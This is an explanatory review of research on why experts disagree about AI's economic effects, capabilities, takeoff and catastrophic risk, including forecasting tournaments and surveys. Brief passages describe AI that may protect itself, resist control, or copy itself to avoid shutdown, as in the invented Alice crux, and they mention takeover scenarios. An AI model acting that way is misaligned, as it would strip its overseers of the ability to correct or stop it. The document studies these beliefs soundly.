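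The count could also miss values that people leave unstated. Koçak and her colleagues answer that the models recovered unstated premises, including 42.5 per cent of all the evaluative ones, and that a months-long project in which opposing experts debated directly also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs. They admit that their scheme has no separate category for arguments about what counts as evidence. Andreessen, for example, told Fridman that the case for an AI catastrophe cannot be tested and is therefore closer to religion than to science. Sorting premises into five kinds does not capture this objection well, because it is aimed at a whole style of argument.

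### Economic effects

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). By 2035 the gap between the extremes is close to a quadrillion dollars. The economist Tom Cunningham compared such forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, sceptics and enthusiasts would predict similar growth if they expected AI to be similarly capable.

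Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and reached the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast economic growth overall and within each scenario. They also gave low and high estimates for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the researchers could work out how uncertain each person was.

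The analysis rests on the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of values is, as the average squared distance from their mean. In a school, the variance of the pupils' heights equals the average variance within each class plus the variance between the classes' average heights. Let *Y* be economic growth and *R* the scenario, either rapid progress or not. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

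where E means an average and the upright bar means "given". The first term is the spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Each of these can come from one person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people. Karger and his colleagues therefore apply the law again, with *I* for the individual forecaster, and get four terms:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

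In order, these measure a forecaster's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, disagreement between forecasters about that growth, a forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between forecasters about which will happen.

An invented example in the paper has two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 or 2.4 per cent. Their uncertainty about which scenario will happen produces 78 per cent of the variance. Disagreement about the pace of AI produces 11 per cent and disagreement about its effects only 3 per cent, which is the pattern Cunningham's view would predict. The real economists' forecasts for 2030 had a very different pattern:

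| Share of the variance in economists' 2030 growth forecasts | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about whether AI would reach that level. Most of the spread in their growth forecasts, however, came from the typical economist's own uncertainty, even with the scenario fixed. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 39.7 per cent of the variance and disagreement about its pace for 0.2 per cent. In their written explanations, economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption, but also ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

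The contrast with Cunningham may arise partly because the studies cover different people. Forecasters' views on the pace of AI affect their growth forecasts only if they think pace matters for growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.0 per cent with slow progress and 3.3 per cent with rapid progress, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. The last term in the formula rises with the square of that gap, so when the gap is small, disagreement about pace contributes almost nothing to disagreement about growth. If everyone believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 20 per cent, their growth forecasts would differ almost entirely because they disagreed about whether rapid progress was coming. Cunningham's comparison includes industry forecasts well above those typical of this survey, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the people with the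 most extreme views.

Karger and his colleagues also raise a problem with the scenarios, which bundle research, coding, creative work and robotics. One economist might imagine rapid progress as brilliant software with clumsy robots, and another might imagine both as excellent. If their growth forecasts then differed, the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics, even though they had imagined different AI capabilities. The researchers think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in software and slower progress in robots.

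The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, and economists disagreed more about the probability of slow progress than about that of rapid progress. A quarter of them put the probability of slow progress below about 17 per cent, and another quarter put it at 60 per cent or more. Because of the merger, any effect of this disagreement on growth forecasts counts as disagreement within a scenario. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart, so merging the scenarios probably explains little of the 16.1 per cent.

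Profession again explained less of the disagreement than people commonly assume. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was between 2.4 and 2.5 per cent in every group, including the public. Economists differed more among themselves, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent. The groups disagreed more when asked to assume rapid AI progress and forecast growth for 2050. The median forecast was then 3.5 per cent among economists and 5.3 per cent among AI experts. These figures come from an unusual group of people, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took about eight hours.

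### Scaling, adoption and self-improvement

The economists' disagreement about AI's effects is largely what Sarma and colleagues call the diffusion crux, and LeCun's dispute with Yampolskiy over whether advanced AI will arrive gradually is close to their takeoff crux. The RAND study identifies evidence that could change minds on both of these and on the capability crux, but it only covers evidence up to early 2026.

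The main disagreement about capabilities is whether larger versions of current systems would be enough for AGI. Those who think so rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its makers add data and computing power. These laws have held across several orders of magnitude. Doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems and to the supply of good human-written text, which could run out between 2026 and 2032. Some add that current systems may be unable to invent the methods that would have to replace them. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly new problems, reason about causes and complete long chains of steps.

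Both sides expect AI to score higher on tests, so higher scores cannot settle their disagreement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, scores rose from roughly 8 per cent for an early model to 37 per cent by the start of 2026. The two sides disagree about whether such gains carry over to problems unlike those in the training data. In mathematics and software they may already carry over, since even LeCun, who thinks AI only reproduces what people know, made an exception for those two fields in October 2026.

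Further gains would not have to come from scale either. Sarma and colleagues point out that better algorithms may contribute more than additional hardware and are hard to forecast, especially when companies keep them secret. The two camps could then agree about the results but disagree about whether the new algorithms are a modest improvement or a new approach. LeCun's main complaint is that language models do not understand the physical world, and exam scores do not test that either.

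Evidence on diffusion is harder to interpret because both sides can explain the same numbers. In a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Research in Denmark found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. These results fit the view that change will be slow, but they also fit a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains arrive.

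Forecasters who imagine the same technology also disagree about how widely people will use it. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist with 62 per cent of working hours in 2050, while the superforecasters expected 33 per cent. Those who expect rapid adoption can reply that far more capable systems would overcome the obstacles to their own adoption, and data collected before such systems exist cannot refute this. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence that accumulates gradually will settle the disagreement.

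The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, though not everyone defines "takeoff" the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even a slow takeoff by this measure would bring faster growth than any in history, so two people could disagree about speed while both expecting an upheaval.

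Sarma and colleagues would track how much AI research AI itself performs, but they warn that more automation might be needed just to keep up the present pace. The evidence so far concerns single tasks. In a 2024 study, AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but the humans made better use of extra time. That advantage may not have lasted. METR measured the length of tasks by how long they take a professional. It found that the length AI agents could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later data suggested that the pace was increasing.

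Completing longer tasks shows what AI can do within a research project, but not how much faster the field advances as a result, so it does not amount to a takeoff. Human-level AI might also run into shortages of hardware or data that do not limit progress today.

### Tools, agents and who has read what

Hinton and Bengio worry most about whether people could control a very capable AI, but none of these cruxes is about that. Field asked about it directly in a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may come to protect itself and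 resist control.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Hinton's fear of dangerous subgoals is a version of this idea. About 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another term was "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it, 15 per cent thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

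Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. This may be true of some people, but the correlation for instrumental convergence is weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The correlation also doesn't show whether the familiarity or the belief came first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about the danger than people who find the idea silly. Nor does it show whether the belief is true. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of climate science are more likely to accept that the climate is warming.

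The correlation may also partly reflect who answered the survey. About 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it. They know the terms from their work, and they were far more worried than the other respondents. Asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people can always turn AIs off, they averaged 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for people in industry. A small group like this can produce much of a weak correlation even if familiarity with the terms changed nobody's mind. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been the most willing to do so.

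The survey also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Sceptics could use this to argue that some people are frightened because they don't understand how the systems work. The evidence for this is a correlation, as it is for the claim that others are calm because they don't know the safety research, so anyone who accepts one explanation on that basis has to take the other seriously.

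Field's experiment is a better test. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three warnings about dangerous technology and one ordinary news article, and asked for their views before and after. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that the readings had any effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey and reading an excerpt for a few minutes does not give someone knowledge of a subject.

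### Stated reasons and hidden motives

All of these studies rely on what people say. Koçak and colleagues note that the reasoning a guest expresses need not be the private reasoning that led to the opinion, and the same is true of an economist's written explanation or a questionnaire answer. Two executives might each tell an interviewer that AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. One may have studied the record of past systems, while the other needs to believe it to keep running the company. The models would extract the same forecast from both and find the same root divergence with Yampolskiy.

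Experts disagree over forecasts and causal claims, where interests, hopes and fears would have the most room to influence what they believe. Somebody who wants AI to be safe, or wants it to be important, can't easily misstate a published test score, because others will check it. That wish can much more easily influence their belief about whether AI will improve gradually over the next twenty years, and they may never notice. But honest experts with little evidence would also disagree most about the future, so the disagreement could reflect motives or thin evidence. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about the experts as well as their arguments, such as whether their forecasts change when they change jobs.

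## How do philosophical commitments lead experts to read the same evidence differently?

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text or images, and experts have drawn opposite conclusions from that figure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most of these people used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They argue that, by some measures, it may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

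Neither side disputes the survey. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that both sides seem to grow more certain as more data arrive. Interests or hopes might explain this, but so might sincere disagreements about how technology changes a society. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that such disagreements matter more than technical ones. They ask why some people expect AGI to transform society and others don't, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They therefore group Hinton, who fears AGI, with Altman, who welcomes it, since both expect it to transform society.

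### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think it is inevitable. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity", a point at which machines cleverer than people would change the world beyond recognition. He was more certain that it would arrive than of the technical route to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Weak transformationalists, such as Nick Bostrom, think a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, but accept that neither is guaranteed.

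The other camp, the sceptics, doubts that AI can or will meet these expectations. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions but reach different conclusions. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for endless growth. Strong sceptics distrust long-range predictions altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, forecast AI's economic effects only ten years ahead. The word "strong" can mislead, because it describes transformationalists who are very sure of a forecast but sceptics who may have no forecast at all.

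Fisher and Severini find three questions on which the camps divide, and think that science can't prove an answer to any of them:

- **Can intelligence be non-biological, and would we recognise it?** Some philosophers think that only living things can be intelligent. Bostrom replies that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons, so machine intelligence could far exceed anything biological.
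- **How long a period can a prediction cover?** Kurzweil fits a single trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s. Many academics regard history on that scale as too loose to support a forecast.
- **What course does technology follow?** If innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates, and if the two keep pace, it stays roughly steady.

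The question about biology probably matters least to the current dispute. A machine that does a lawyer's work will change the legal profession whether or not it understands the law. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical on most other points, accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable.

Both camps have reason to be cautious about long-range prediction. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but internet use in the United States has passed 90 per cent.

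The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis shows why data may not settle questions about the course of technology for a long time. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that after *t* years it is 2^t. An S-curve that starts at the same point and rises towards a ceiling of 1,000 is given by 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t). After five years the values are 32 and 31, too close for any real measurement to distinguish. After ten years they are 1,024 and 506. An analyst in year five has to choose between the curves on other grounds, such as a general belief about whether growth meets limits.

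By year ten, however, the data would fit one curve better, so evidence can bear on the question. Fisher and Severini concede that many scientific debates about AI are technical, including the one about how far current methods can scale. Acemoglu raises one such technical question when he argues that AI trained on human behaviour will not surpass people at tasks with no clear measure of success, such as management. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, but this doesn't refute him, because a computer can check a proof. Researchers can test whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks like management.

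Technical findings do change forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group changed its model to allow for the training an AI needs before it can benefit from better software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, explains that this made a very fast takeoff less likely. They still expect a takeoff, so technical evidence has changed their dates and speeds but not their camp, roughly as Fisher and Severini would predict.

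### Electricity or a new kind of mind

People often predict an unfamiliar event by looking at what happened in a group of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a young driver's risk from the accident records of other young drivers. AI has no obvious reference class, and the one a forecaster chooses can determine the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them and spreading them through society as separate steps, and find limits on how fast each can happen. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

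Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays in AI. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to change slowly however fast laboratories advance, so they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

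The AI Futures Project's best-known work is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and go from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months. The group described the scenario as highly uncertain and later estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group compares advanced AI to the arrival of a cleverer kind of creature. It argues that if the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart were due in a few years, the most useful thing to know about him would be that he was more intelligent.

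The AI Futures Project also denies that cautious institutions determine how quickly AI is put to use. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but many doctors already consult ChatGPT on their own initiative. The users who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies can use a new model in their own research immediately. The project interprets the slow progress of self-driving cars differently too. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it concludes that present AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve.

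Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also reject the comparison with Mozart, because they think people are powerful more because of their tools than their biology. They would instead compare AI with people who are using AI. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better one.

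Forecasters who use either reference class assume part of what they are trying to show. Electricity is a good guide to how quickly people adopt a tool, but electric motors never designed better motors, as AI might design better AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. Forecasters who compare AI to a cleverer creature assume that it will become an agent with abilities far beyond those of people and their tools. Because no species has ever built its successor, that comparison also gives them almost no basis for predicting dates.

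The two teams have since narrowed their dispute. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be a normal technology if strong AGI were in use within a decade. The three members of the AI Futures Project who signed gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two teams now disagree largely about whether and how strong AGI will arrive.

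### Different starting points

A reference class also affects how far new evidence should move someone. An expert who classes AI with earlier technologies, none of which made human work dispensable, may start with a very low probability that it will transform society. Statisticians call such a starting point a prior. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

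The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will be transformative and Ben thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. They then learn of a finding that both consider ten times more likely if AI will be transformative than if it won't. Anna's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1 and Ben's from 1:99 to 10:99. More findings follow, each as strong as the first and independent of it.

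| Findings so far | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| One | 91% | 9% |
| Two | 99% | 50% |
| Three | 99.9% | 91% |

After one finding, the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to 82, although both read the evidence the same way and change their odds by the same factor. An observer at that point might wrongly conclude that one of them was ignoring the facts. The gap returns to 49 points after a second finding and falls to 9 after a third, so enough shared evidence would bring their estimates close together.

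More evidence would not bring Anna and Ben closer together if they disagreed about what the findings meant. Suppose each finding is a record score on a programming test. Anna still thinks such a record is ten times as likely if AI will be transformative, but Ben expects AI to do well on tests whether or not it transforms anything. His likelihood ratio is 1, so after two records Anna puts the probability of transformative AI at 99 per cent and Ben still puts it at 1 per cent. A hundred more records would not change his estimate. If he thought the records twice as likely in a transformed world, he would need seven of them to pass 50 per cent. He might also reasonably treat several records by one model as a single finding, since a system that does well on one programming test will usually do well on the next.

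The two teams disagree in a similar way. In their joint statement, both expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will reveal little about real work, because the tests measure the parts of a job that are easiest to score. A model can do well in a bar exam, for example, without being able to practise law. The AI Futures Project's members accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some tests of AI research as important evidence that AI will soon automate that research.

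Ben's position is reasonable only if he can also name a result that would change his mind. Narayanan and Kapoor have named recursive self-improvement, and they are developing measures meant to show when AI agents become able to transform particular fields. They would still object to being compared to Ben, because they doubt that such probabilities mean much. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Their objection to the precision of a figure like 1 per cent is fair, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI will still act as if the danger were large or small, even if nobody writes down a number.

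### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists can justify their belief that AGI is coming only by showing that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that technology will continue to progress exponentially. If each claim had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 per cent. A strong transformationalist would have to be certain of all three.

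*AI 2027* doesn't need to prove that much for its argument to work. AI could automate AI research even if technology as a whole didn't progress exponentially and no one agreed that the AI was truly intelligent. The claim that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies also needs support, and a low prior doesn't provide it.

In policy, the side that bears the burden of proof loses when nothing can be proved. Suppose the best available estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent, and nobody can confirm or refute it. If companies must prove their systems are safe, they will fail and the government will restrict them. If the government must prove the systems are dangerous, it will fail and the companies will carry on. Two officials could accept the same estimate and give opposite advice because they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

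Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want restrictions must justify them, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They therefore want governments to pay for better evidence.

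The AI Futures Project rejects setting speculative risks aside. The asteroid is also a doubtful comparison, because astronomers could measure its path from a safe distance, while some evidence about a superintelligent AI might appear only after someone had built one. If the first serious failure could be the last, as Yampolskiy fears, waiting for proof is dangerous in a way that it wasn't for the asteroid.

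Fear of an unrecoverable mistake motivates the group's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers learn to make AI reliably do what people intend and governments keep the process reversible. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

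Not everyone who worries about irreversible mistakes favours restrictions, though. Suppose that two advisers both put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and agree that strict licensing would cut it to 3 per cent. One supports licensing because society could recover from a delay but not from extinction. The other thinks licensing would also create a 3 per cent chance of leaving power permanently in the hands of a few companies and governments. She opposes it because, on her estimates, it would add more risk of lasting harm than it removed. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed if one widely used model failed.

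In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's case that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan refined their position in reply in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argued that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification when it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm or bypasses the usual process of making laws. They prefer to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also acknowledge that a company must reorganise before it benefits much from AI, whereas an attacker does not have to. It is therefore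 possible to believe, as Thompson does, that AI will affect the economy like a normal technology and still be unusually dangerous.

Despite their philosophical differences, both teams support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, since these would help whichever side is right. They find it much harder to agree on whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download and modify. Releasing them would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain.

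### An ideology behind the pursuit of AGI

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harsher claim that the wish to build AGI comes from a family of ideologies more than from science. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to surpass human limits; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and believe that its prejudices survive among people who build AGI. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres regard the outlook as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

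The history that Fisher and Severini present supports part of this account. They trace ideas from Vinge and Kurzweil to Altman, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming future "unstoppable". They also suspect that the same ideas influenced the surveys Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, since about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' organisers. This is evidence that a set of beliefs spread through the field, but not that eugenic attitudes spread with them.

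One reply is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or useful. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, and scientists of every political view still use their methods. Gebru and Torres could answer that origins matter more for goals than for methods, because a goal's origins may affect whose interests the builders of AGI consider. Showing this would require evidence about the builders' decisions as well as what they have read.

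Another objection is that the bundle groups opponents together. Many of the people who most want to slow or stop AGI come from effective altruism and related movements, as do some of the people building it, so membership of these movements is a poor guide to what someone wants done.

Money and rivalry could also drive the pursuit of AGI without any ideology. In 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and a military can want an advantage over its rivals without believing in transhumanism. Vinge predicted such competition decades ago. Fisher and Severini add that belief and competition can reinforce each other. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to think it was.

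Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. They say nobody can properly test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose, and they urge researchers to build AI for specific tasks instead. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider AGI a vague goal, and argue that people might not be able to tell whether it existed even after someone had built it.

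## Why do experts stay apart after sharing evidence and arguing?

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI, rewarded them for engaging with each other, and found that they hardly changed their views.

### Prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. They estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers would kill much of humanity. They revised their forecasts and written reasons in four stages while working in teams.

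Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that such tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and few short-term events can stand in for the long-term outcome. The institute therefore also gave prizes for good written explanations. For dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters give their own estimates and also predict those of the other superforecasters and experts, with the closest predictions scoring highest. This rewards forecasters for understanding what others think, whether or not those views about AI are right.

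The median forecasts on AI, as Rose Hadshar reported them with the institute, were far apart when the tournament ended:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
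| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The people who did best at reciprocal scoring tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, a group of only five people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, lower than even the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters did better than the experts because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts, and members of a small community who often discuss forecasts could do that without knowing more about AI.

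Different timelines explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so a sixfold difference remained. The figures for extinction by 2200 were 3 and 7 per cent. The two groups were closer on short-term progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

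The superforecasters also took the danger seriously. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough, or that the best advocates for taking AI risk seriously had been missing. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify what would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

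The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each to put that chance above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from organisations such as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

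The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The arguments had even less effect than these small changes suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Only one cited something they seem to have learned from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

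Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

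### Scoring a crux

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that events would answer by 2030. To be useful, a crux must have a reasonable chance of being answered either way, and the answer must matter to the forecaster. The institute combined these requirements in a score called the value of information. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a "yes" to the crux, then

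value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where *D* measures how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms (to base 10 here) give changes between small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would.

Alice, an invented forecaster, gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28 per cent; if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. The distances are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the question scores 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. Her question scores about 2 per cent of that, which is close to the scores of the concerned group's best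 cruxes.

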